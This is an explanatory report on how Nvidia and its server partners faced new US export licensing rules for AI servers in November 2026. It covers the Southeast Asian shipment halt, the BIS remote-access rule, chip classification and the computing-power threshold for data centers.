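# How Nvidia and its server partners worked to comply with US cloud export licensing in November 2026

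## The shipment halt and the rule behind it

On November 26, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing those chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had begun requiring export licenses to send such servers to those four countries and Brazil. Nvidia's partners include Dell and Supermicro, two American companies that build the chips into servers and sell them. According to *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a Reuters summary of the report published in Business Standard, partners such as these told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship.

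The Financial Times cited three people familiar with the matter, who indicated that it was unclear whether the halt would last only while Nvidia and its partners worked out how to comply. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond to Reuters, but Reuters had contacted them outside business hours on Thanksgiving Day in the United States, so little follows from their silence. *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Deccan Chronicle, relays the Financial Times report, as the Reuters story does, so the two agency stories count as one piece of evidence.

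The reported halt does not fully match the rule. Brazil is on the government's list but is not part of the halt. The rule also largely exempts buyers with American headquarters, while the Reuters summary mentions no exception for them. The summary also omits the date of Nvidia's instruction and the number of servers involved. The rule allows shipments with a license, but a company that has no license yet and is unsure which of its orders need one can comply by shipping nothing. That is probably the simplest explanation of the halt, though nobody at the three companies has given it to Reuters on the record.

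### From the chip to the renter

A server ordered for a data center in Malaysia involves several companies. Nvidia designs the chips and pays a foundry, a contract chip factory, to make them. A server maker buys the chips and mounts them in a machine with ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. It sells the machine to a cloud provider, sometimes through a distributor. The cloud provider installs the server, connects it to many others and rents out time on the cluster. The renter, perhaps in another country, uploads its data and programs over the internet and collects the results without ever handling the machine.

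Nvidia controls the supply of chips. Once it has sold them to Dell, Dell ordinarily decides whether to ship the finished server, and Reuters does not explain how Nvidia could forbid it. Nvidia's leverage is probably commercial, since a server maker that ignored its wishes would risk its next allocation of chips. The server maker controls the shipment's address, date and export paperwork. The cloud provider decides who may log in, how many chips they can use and for how long. The renter decides what the chips compute, and the cloud provider may not be able to see it.

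This division of control makes compliance awkward. Whoever ships the server is the first party responsible for getting a license. But one of the two new license requirements depends on who will rent the server. The shipper may have to learn that from the cloud provider, which may not have signed up its customers yet.

### Export, reexport, transfer and knowledge

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export rules and issues licenses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover commercial goods and technology with possible military uses. The EAR control advanced AI chips, and the servers containing them, according to their performance. This report calls these products advanced computing items.

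US jurisdiction follows the item, so a controlled server remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the country and changes hands. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the EAR also cover certain foreign-made items that derive from US technology or software, even if those items were never in the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that BIS has kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced computing. A server maker therefore cannot avoid the license requirement simply by building in Taiwan or Mexico.

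Three kinds of transaction can call for a license:

- An export, as BIS defines it in *§ 734.13 Export*, is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts too.
- A reexport, under *§ 734.14 Reexport*, includes sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.
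- An in-country transfer, under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in the end use or the end user of an item within the same foreign country.

The November rule covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Shipping a server to Malaysia from Texas is an export, and shipping it from a plant in Taiwan is a reexport. If a factory in Malaysia assembles the server and hands it to a Malaysian buyer, that is an in-country transfer. A change of end use also counts as a transfer, so a server can undergo one without moving if its owner starts using it for a different purpose.

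For exports, the EAR make the exporter responsible for deciding whether a shipment needs a license. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) quoted the definition of an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. In a direct sale by Dell to a Malaysian cloud provider, that would normally be Dell. Dell would still have this duty whether Nvidia told it to stop the shipment or to go ahead.

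Some license requirements also depend on what the shipper knows. "Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the EAR than in everyday speech, and includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids them, so a server maker doesn't protect itself by declining to ask awkward questions.

However, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security allows a company to rely on what its customer states unless a "red flag", or warning sign, appears or the EAR expressly require more. If a red flag appears, the company must inquire into the end use, the end user and the final destination. The November rule leans stricter, since it calls for chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

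### How renting escaped control

BIS already required a license to send advanced computing items to a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. The requirement also applied to foreign subsidiaries, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy an advanced Nvidia server without a license, but it could rent the use of one.

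The reason is the opinion BIS wrote on January 13, 2009, in answer to a request from the previous October. The request described customers who used other people's computers to store data or run predetermined programs, and included five questions about how the EAR applied. BIS replied that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign user exported the results of its computations, the provider would not normally count as the exporter.

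BIS did attach limits, but they did not affect ordinary commercial computing. A provider that sent its customers controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would be exporting them. An American provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

A second inquiry concerned online stores in which customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied the 2009 reasoning and found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data and gets processed data back while the program stays on the server. BIS left open whether such an arrangement might involve an export of technology.

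The same logic applied to clusters of AI chips, which neither inquiry had described. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar a data center from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. For a company that wants to train an AI model, owning chips and renting them differ mostly in cost and convenience. The control on sales was therefore weaker the more chips were available to rent outside China.

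The new rule includes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable. A cloud provider that relied on the old opinions may therefore face a dispute over its past conduct as well as a new requirement.

The 2009 opinion also contains an early version of the method BIS now uses. Some computers had gone abroad under a license exception that restricted which nationals could use them. BIS held that this restriction would still apply if the new owner used the computer to provide a service outside the EAR, so a condition on the hardware could limit its rental. But BIS declined to enforce this on clouds, because a cloud spreads work over many machines and it may be impossible to tell which machine a given user has reached. The November rule avoids this problem by counting computing power across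 a whole data center, or several linked ones, so nobody has to trace a user to a particular server.

### The two license requirements

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes public comments. It creates two license requirements. The destination license requirement applies to advanced computing items going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Shipments for companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the shipper meets reporting conditions. The end-use license requirement applies worldwide when the party making the shipment or transfer has knowledge that the items will serve a data center that provides significant compute,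 directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media, are excluded.

The two requirements can overlap. A server for a Malaysian-owned data center needs a license because of its destination, regardless of who rents the compute. If the data center also rents significant compute to a Chinese company, the end-use requirement applies. The same server going to Japan would not need a license for its destination but could still need one for its end use.

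The end-use requirement still applies after delivery. If a data center opens with only Malaysian customers and signs a large Chinese one a year later, BIS treats that as a change in use, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must then get a license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the party holding the server had no part in the original sale. Under the usual *de minimis* allowance, a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if its controlled US content is small enough, but the allowance does not remove the license requirement once there is knowledge of a prohibited use.

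BIS has made the shipment and use of the hardware depend on who rents it, but it has not declared that renting out a computer is an export. Wiley Rein therefore finds that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. The new requirement appears not to cover servers inside the United States, even when the renter is Chinese, because a server that never leaves the country is not exported or reexported, and an in-country transfer can only happen in a foreign country.

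The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the destination list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, so a server order that needs no license by destination today could need one before it leaves the factory. Commerce also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

Two other parts of the rule are less directly related to the halted servers. One makes it harder for foundries and chip packagers to treat certain advanced chips as uncontrolled, depending on where the chip's designer is. The other formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan. The government has replaced it with a narrower license requirement that it intends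 to enforce.

The official text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A footnote attributes the wording to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which replaces the old terms with the new ones. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the kind Nvidia already sells, not a separate class of product or a machine more capable than people.

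### When the rule took effect

The official documents and the news reports give these dates:

- **November 15, 2026.** BIS dates its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), to this Sunday. It describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.
- **November 16.** BIS files the rule for public inspection, the step before official publication. Law firms generally treat this as the date of issue.
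- **November 19.** The rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes effect the same day.
- **November 26.** The Financial Times reports the halt.
- **January 19, 2027.** The period for public comments ends.

Both license requirements have applied to new shipments since November 19, so accounts that give the whole rule a 90-day delay are wrong. The 90 days apply only to data centers that were already providing significant compute to restricted-country companies before that date. Those that want to continue must get a license within that time. A separate 30-day clause protects some shipments that were already on their way, if they meet certain conditions. Neither provision applies to a new server order for Malaysia.

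Exporters had four days between the press release and the start of the license requirements. In that time, a server maker with orders in production for five countries would have had to find out who owned each buyer and who was going to rent the machines. Morrison Foerster writes that industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others.

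## Deciding which orders need a license

From November 19, a server maker had to sort its open orders into those it could ship freely, those it could ship if it filed reports, and those that needed a license. The agency stories on the halt do not describe how Nvidia's partners went about this. But the questions follow from the EAR, and a firm in the position of Dell or Supermicro would have to answer them for every order:

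1. Is the product an advanced computing item that is subject to the EAR?
2. Is it going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to another country with a destination license requirement?
3. If so, does the buyer or its ultimate parent have its headquarters in the United States?
4. Is the buyer a restricted-country company?
5. Does the exporter know that the data center will provide significant compute to a restricted-country company?

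If the answer to the first question is no, these controls do not apply and the exporter can stop. Otherwise it has to go through the whole list, because the destination, the buyer's ownership and the end use fall under separate provisions, any one of which can require a license. American ownership removes only the requirement based on destination. An item can also be subject to the EAR without needing a license, since, as BIS explains in the opening part of the regulations, a license is required only where another provision requires it. Some of those provisions are not specific to AI chips, such as the Entity List, which names particular foreign companies, so an order that passes all five questions may still need a license.

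### Classifying the server

Each type of controlled product has an export control classification number (ECCN), which the exporter has to identify. For a server containing Nvidia chips, the exporter would normally start from Nvidia's own classification of the chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the end-use license requirement covers ECCNs 3A090 (except 3A090.c) and 4A090, the related ".z" entries, and associated software and technology.

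Entry 3A090 covers chips. Since October 2023, its top tier, 3A090.a, has included any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has more than three times the threshold TPP. A chip with a lower TPP can also qualify if its performance is high enough relative to its area. Entry 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips, so a chip is still controlled when it is mounted in a server.

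Nearly every server can encrypt data, so an exporter might classify an AI server under the entries for encryption products, 5A002 and 5A992, and overlook the chip controls. The .z entries, 5A002.z and 5A992.z, address this by identifying encryption products that also meet the performance test for advanced computing.

The exception, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS controls this memory separately when a company ships it on its own. The exception doesn't help a server maker, because a finished Nvidia chip that contains this memory still falls under 3A090.a.

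The first question is probably the easiest one for the halted servers. It is harder to answer when an order includes older or weaker chips, or equipment such as racks and cooling units, which do not become advanced computing items just because they will be installed beside one.

### Servers built outside the United States

Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, even goods that are only passing through. But many AI servers never enter the country. Foundries in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and server makers assemble machines in places such as Taiwan, Mexico and Southeast Asia.

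The United States has jurisdiction over those servers mainly through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, § 734.9(h) of the EAR. A chip can fall under the rule if its maker produced it directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from US technology. The chip, or the computer containing it, must also meet the performance test. Nvidia does much of its design work in the United States, and its foundries use American equipment, so it would be hard to argue that its advanced chips fall outside the rule.

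The rule did not always apply to every destination. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert on BIS's October 2023 changes, it then covered shipments to countries that BIS had placed in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 over national security, missile or arms embargo concerns, except those also on certain lists of closer partners. It applied worldwide only if the item was for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. Under that version, a server built in Taiwan for a Malaysian-owned data center could have been outside US jurisdiction.

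The AI Diffusion Rule widened this in January 2025. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement that included items subject to the EAR only through the foreign direct product rule. In November 2026 BIS dropped the worldwide license requirement but kept the worldwide jurisdiction. If BIS had returned to the 2023 scope for both, a server maker could have avoided much of the new destination license requirement by filling Malaysian orders from a Taiwanese plant.

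The usual *de minimis* allowance doesn't exempt these servers either. For most destinations, a foreign-made product is not subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up no more than 25% of its value. A $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts would normally be exempt. But the foreign direct product rule has no percentage test. It depends on how the chips were produced, so a server with very little American content by value can still be subject to the EAR.

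BIS has ruled out the allowance for the end-use license requirement in another way, through what Morrison Foerster calls a "see-through" provision. A covered US-origin item stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made product or mixes it with one.

### The five countries and the rest of the map

The destination license requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) of the EAR, also covers transfers within the five countries. A distributor that had servers in a Singapore warehouse on November 19 and then sold them to a Singaporean company would need a license, even though they were already in the country before the rule took effect.

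The size of an order to Thailand appears not to affect whether it needs a license, so a university in Bangkok that orders one server is in the same position as a company that orders a thousand. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold for significant compute applies to the end-use license requirement, and BIS does not use it to decide which shipments to Thailand need a license. According to Gayed (2026) in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for limited amounts of computing power, called Low Processing Performance.

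Some destinations other than the five countries also need a license. Morrison Foerster reads the November rule as restoring earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, to which BIS has added the five countries. Group D:4 has long included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An exporter that checked an order only against the five countries could miss a requirement that predates the rule.

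The rules for most other countries became simpler on November 19, when the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement ended. The rule would have required a license for every destination, with exceptions for close allies, and would have put more than 120 countries under national limits on computing power. BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce it, but the requirement formally remained in place for another 18 months. During that time, a company shipping AI servers to a local buyer in Poland was relying on BIS's promise.

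According to Gayed, BIS also deleted License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Data Center Validated End User, a program for approving trusted data center operators in advance. It also removed entry 4E091, which controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The loss of the first two probably matters most to server makers, since any company that had planned its Southeast Asian sales around either one has to apply for an ordinary license instead.

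Morrison Foerster writes that BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is more careful than Gayed's description of the whole rule as rescinded. Two surviving parts are important for servers: the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule and License Exception ACM, an exception for manufacturing.

### American buyers and the monthly reports

According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion for American companies applies only if the American company is the ultimate consignee or the end user. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, not a freight forwarder or other middleman.

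Whether an order qualifies therefore depends on the customer's nationality. A sale to a Malaysian cloud provider does not qualify just because Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro are American, but a Malaysian subsidiary of an American company can qualify through its parent.

Some common arrangements are harder to classify. If an American company owns its servers but keeps them in a Malaysian landlord's building, the exclusion should apply, because the company still receives and uses the machines. If a Malaysian cloud provider instead buys the servers and rents all of them to the American company, the provider is the ultimate consignee, and the exclusion would apply only if the renter counted as the end user. That seems doubtful, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that renting out computing capacity sends no commodity to the renter, and its November rule refers to semiconductors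 "destined to" American companies. An exporter could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but it would be risky to ship on the assumption of a favorable answer.

The exclusion has become a political issue in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule for American firms but rejects limits on investors from other countries. Malaysia's position does not change the exporter's duty under US law.

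According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports. In a direct sale that would normally be the server maker, even though the American buyer knows more about who owns it and how it plans to use the machines.

Gayed describes a monthly reporting requirement in § 743.10 of the EAR but is inconsistent about when it started, giving December 1, 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle in one place and as the first deadline in another. If it was the deadline, a server maker that shipped to an American company's Malaysian site on November 20 had less than two weeks to prepare and file its report, whereas a cycle starting that day would presumably make the first report due after the end of December. Because the exclusion depends on the reports, missing one could turn a lawful shipment into an unlicensed one, so a cautious exporter would have worked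 to the earlier date.

Other provisions in the same part of the EAR are a rough guide to what goes into the reports. Long-standing reports on certain sensitive exports list the item's classification, the number of units and the country of ultimate destination. To check that a sale qualified for this exclusion, BIS would also need the recipient's name and the location of its headquarters or its ultimate parent's. A server maker would be wise to record all of this for each shipment, along with the data center's address, since it would need the same facts if BIS questioned the sale later.

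### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The license requirement for companies from restricted countries is three years old, so a server maker should already have had a procedure for it. But the requirement's history is confusing, and some sales may have been made without the required license as a result.

BIS introduced the requirement on November 17, 2023. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it began as an end-user control in § 744.23(a)(3) and covered all advanced computing items. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the more powerful ".a" items into § 742.6, making it part of the worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new compliance requirements.

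This left exporters unsure whether BIS had suspended the older license requirement along with the newer one. The requirement for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, was now in a provision that BIS had largely promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster describes a general lack of clarity after May 2025 about the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier policy.

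On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a license to send advanced computing items to a restricted-country company anywhere outside the United States. BIS reasoned that this requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise of non-enforcement applied only to items that were not for restricted-country companies. This is a reasonable account of what BIS intended, but it is less convincing about what exporters should have understood, since BIS issued the guidance in response to questions on exactly this point.

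Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement, during which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The 18-month figure looks too high, because the guidance came about sixteen and a half months after the AI Diffusion Rule was published and only about a year after the non-enforcement announcement.

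Under the guidance, bona fide data center operators who were otherwise complying with the EAR could continue to use, store, service and dispose of their advanced computing items until further notice. The guidance also pointed companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which suggests that BIS expected some of them to report past sales.

License exceptions are of little use for these buyers because the guidance allows only those listed in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii). In 2024, BIS had already amended its restrictions on exceptions to refer to companies, wherever located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2024).

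The November rule treats the headquarters requirement as current law, so exporters no longer have to work out whether it is in force for new orders. They still have to establish who ultimately owns the buyer, which can take much longer than working out what the rule requires.

### What the exporter knows about the renters

The end-use license requirement in § 744.24 depends on who will rent the server, not on who buys it or where it is located. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country under a US arms embargo, and the data center can be anywhere outside the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. An exporter relying on that description would check the data center's address and miss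 a Chinese company renting it from abroad.

According to Morrison Foerster, a server maker has to decide whether an order needs a license based on what it knows when it ships, including what it should infer from warning signs. If the cloud provider later signs a large Chinese customer, that alone does not make the original shipment unlawful, but the server maker would have to consider the new customer before sending more servers to the site.

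The other requirements on the list depend much less on knowledge, which is probably why sorting naturally begins with destination. A company can pick out the orders for Malaysia from its own shipping records in an afternoon, but it needs answers from its customers to apply the end-use license requirement.

### Factories and goods already in transit

Southeast Asia makes and assembles computer hardware and also uses it. If every advanced chip entering Malaysia or Thailand needed an individual license, the destination license requirement could interrupt production of servers meant for other countries.

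The AI Diffusion Rule created License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing). BIS kept the exception when it rescinded most of that rule, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development. In its original form, the exception let companies send advanced computing items without a license to private-sector firms for development, production or storage. It excluded recipients that were located in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there.

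If those terms still apply, Nvidia could send chips to a contract manufacturer in Malaysia, which could install them in servers and store the finished machines in a warehouse. Handing the servers to a Malaysian cloud provider to run would be an in-country transfer and would need a license. The exception would not cover it, since operating a data center is not production or storage. Sending the same servers to a local buyer in Japan would be a reexport to a country with no destination license requirement. The manufacturer therefore has to track which order each server is for, because identical machines can need different treatment. The Reuters summary of the halt mentions servers going to the four countries but not chips going to factories there.

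The other relief, the 30-day clause for shipments already en route, is temporary. BIS has included such clauses in many earlier rules, typically to cover goods that were aboard a carrier or on the dock for loading when the new requirement began. The goods must have been moving under an actual order and have been lawful to ship before the requirement, and the shipment must be completed by a fixed date. Thirty days from November 19 is December 19, 2026.

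If the November clause follows that pattern, a server on a plane to Kuala Lumpur on November 19 could continue, but one still on the assembly line could not, even if the customer had paid for it months before. A server maker relying on the clause would want transport documents showing where the goods were that day.

Johnson reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses, but that period applies only to existing rentals, and a pending sale does not count as a shipment in transit. An exporter that relied on this press report could have made unlicensed shipments for three months.

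### Four invented orders

The following orders are all for servers with current Nvidia data center chips, and none of the servers had left the factory by November 19. The table shows how each requirement applies.

| Order | Destination | Buyer's headquarters | End use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company's own site in Johor, Malaysia | Exempt if the exporter reports | No license | No license, if no large Chinese renters | Ship and report |
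| A Singapore-owned cloud provider in Singapore with only local customers | License | No license | No license | License needed |
| The same provider, renting significant compute to a Chinese firm | License | No license | License | License needed on two grounds |
| A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Thailand | License | License | Depends on the size and use of the site | License needed on at least two grounds |

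Only the Johor order can go ahead without a license, and that could easily change. If the buyer plans to rent significant compute at the site to a Chinese AI developer, the end-use license requirement applies even though the buyer is an American company. The server maker would have to ask about this before shipping. The Reuters summary mentions no exception for American buyers in Malaysia. If Nvidia's instruction did cover them, it stopped some orders that the rule allows.

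The Thai order already needed a license before November 2026 because the buyer is a restricted-country company. Moving the delivery to Germany would remove the destination license requirement but not this older one. A server maker that finds this order among its halted shipments should also check for earlier sales to the same buyer, especially between May 2025 and May 2026, when the older requirement's status was unclear.

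In the two Singapore orders, who the renters are affects what the server maker has to tell BIS when it applies for a license and what the cloud provider may do afterward, but it does not affect whether the maker needs a license.

The renters matter more if the Singapore company orders the servers for a site in Japan, because the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement. The order can ship without a license if all the customers are local or if the Chinese firm rents no more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. Above that amount, the order needs a license unless the firm is using the machines for a commercial recommender system. The server maker cannot classify the order until it knows how much computing power the Chinese firm will be able to use.

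## Measuring whether a data center crosses the computing threshold

A data center provides significant compute if it gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To apply that threshold to an order for Japan, a server maker has to convert chips into TPP, which is simple arithmetic, and then decide which chips to count, which is harder. Two reasonable people could reach totals that differ by thousands of chips.

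### From chips to TPP

The notes to entry 3A090 in the EAR define the measure like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the chip's work when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Their data sheets already include the doubling, so an exporter only has to multiply the listed rate by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

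Nvidia lists the standard H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* (2026) lists about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is the same.

| Chip | Peak dense rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
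|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 9,000 at 4 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 (per AI chip) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 86 |

Companies buy these chips in servers and racks. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so a data center crosses the threshold with its 95th server. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and has a TPP of 4,320,000. Two racks have a total TPP of 8,640,000, and three have 12,960,000.

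The Rubin row is the least certain. When Nvidia presented that chip in January 2026, it gave two 4-bit rates, and the table uses the lower one, which is for training. At the higher rate of 50,000, which is for running models, the chip's TPP would be 200,000, and a single rack of 72 would exceed the threshold. The H100 result is also close, since 758 chips exceed the threshold by only 656 TPP, and rounding the chip's speed slightly differently would change the count to 759. A server maker with an order near the threshold should get the official TPP from Nvidia rather than rely on a data sheet.

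On its data sheets, Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" rate, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. TPP uses the dense rate, without this shortcut. An exporter that used the sparse rate for the H100 would calculate twice the correct TPP, conclude that 379 chips were too many, and apply for a license it didn't need. Using the wrong bit length is more dangerous because it can make the TPP too low. At 8 bits, a GB300 chip comes out at only 40,000 TPP, so an exporter that checked only that length would think it could supply 300 chips when the real limit is 200.

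### What a cluster at the threshold can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the control by saying that companies can use computing power at the threshold to train or run advanced models, including models that could support weapons development or cyber-espionage.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same run would take roughly five months on 757 H100s, the most a customer could rent without crossing the threshold. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, so developing such a model from scratch on this cluster would take longer.

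V3 was nearly two years old when the November rule took effect, and leading developers now train on far larger clusters. A company limited to 757 H100s could not keep up with them. It could still train smaller models or adapt an existing large model to a particular task, which takes much less computing power.

Running a model takes less hardware than training it. V3 fits on one server with eight H200s, so a cluster just under the threshold could run about 94 copies at once. The end-use license requirement covers running models as well as training them, so a Chinese company that only wants to offer its chatbot to customers in Southeast Asia would need to count the chips it rents for that.

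### Which chips count

TechPowerUp reads "aggregate TPP" as the combined TPP of every AI chip in the facility, while Morrison Foerster describes a control that applies when *access* exceeds the threshold. If a data center in Tokyo has 10,000 H100s and rents 100 of them to a Chinese game studio, the facility has a TPP of about 158 million, but the studio has access to less than 1.6 million.

Morrison Foerster's reading is probably right. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to data centers that provide "access to a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies, so the volume refers to what the customer gets. Under TechPowerUp's reading, a big cloud provider would need a license for almost any rental to a Chinese company, and the threshold would exempt only small providers.

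Even so, it isn't always clear how much computing power a customer can access. Some customers rent particular machines, while others submit jobs to a shared pool, where the provider's software assigns each job to whatever is free. A customer that never uses more than 300 chips at a time might be able to reach all 2,000 in the pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country companies from the rest. This would also help the provider defend its figure for how much power those companies can access.

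TPP is a rate, so an idle chip has as much of it as a busy one, which suggests counting capacity rather than use. A customer that rents 800 H100s for an hour would then exceed the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year would stay under it despite getting more than 7,000 times as many chip-hours. To limit total computation, BIS would have needed a different unit. The unit doesn't settle how to count shared chips, though. If two Chinese companies use the same 500 chips at different times of day, a provider could count those chips once, because there are only 500 of them, or twice, because it has sold access to them twice.

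That example also assumes that a provider has to add its Chinese customers together. BIS's introduction uses both "an entity" and "companies". Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each, they have about 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million together. The definitions in § 744.24 take precedence over BIS's introduction and any law firm's paraphrase. If a provider still found both readings possible after studying the definitions, it could ask BIS for an opinion, and it would be safer to add the customers together until BIS answered. It seems clearer that subsidiaries of the same Chinese parent should be added together, since otherwise any company could avoid the threshold by setting up a second subsidiary.

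Rentals through intermediaries also count, because the control covers indirect access. TechPowerUp gives the example of a cloud reseller that trains models for a Chinese firm. To count correctly, a provider therefore has to find out, through vetting, who its customers' customers are.

The size of a new order is a poor guide to whether it needs a license. Suppose the operator of a data center in Japan already rents 700 H100s there to a Chinese company and orders 20 more servers, with 160 chips, for the same customer. The new chips have a TPP of only 2.5 million, but they bring the customer's total to 13.6 million. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the requirement applies to items for use in a data center that provides significant compute, so it doesn't seem to matter which customer will use them. Once the data center crosses the threshold, a few servers for a Japanese bank would apparently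 need a license as well.

### Linked data centers

BIS applies the threshold to linked data centers as if they were one, because a provider could otherwise easily stay under a per-building limit by spreading a customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that work together because their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. A digital connection is enough, so the sites do not have to be next to each other.

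Take a Japanese provider with 2,000 H100s in Tokyo and another 2,000 in Osaka. It rents 400 at each site to a Chinese AI developer:

- Tokyo: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP
- Osaka: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP
- Both sites: 12,665,600 TPP

If the provider runs the two sites separately, the developer is well below the threshold at each. If the provider's software sends the developer's jobs to whichever site has free chips and keeps the developer's data at both, the sites are linked and their combined total exceeds the threshold. The provider would then have to take back 43 chips to bring the total below the threshold.

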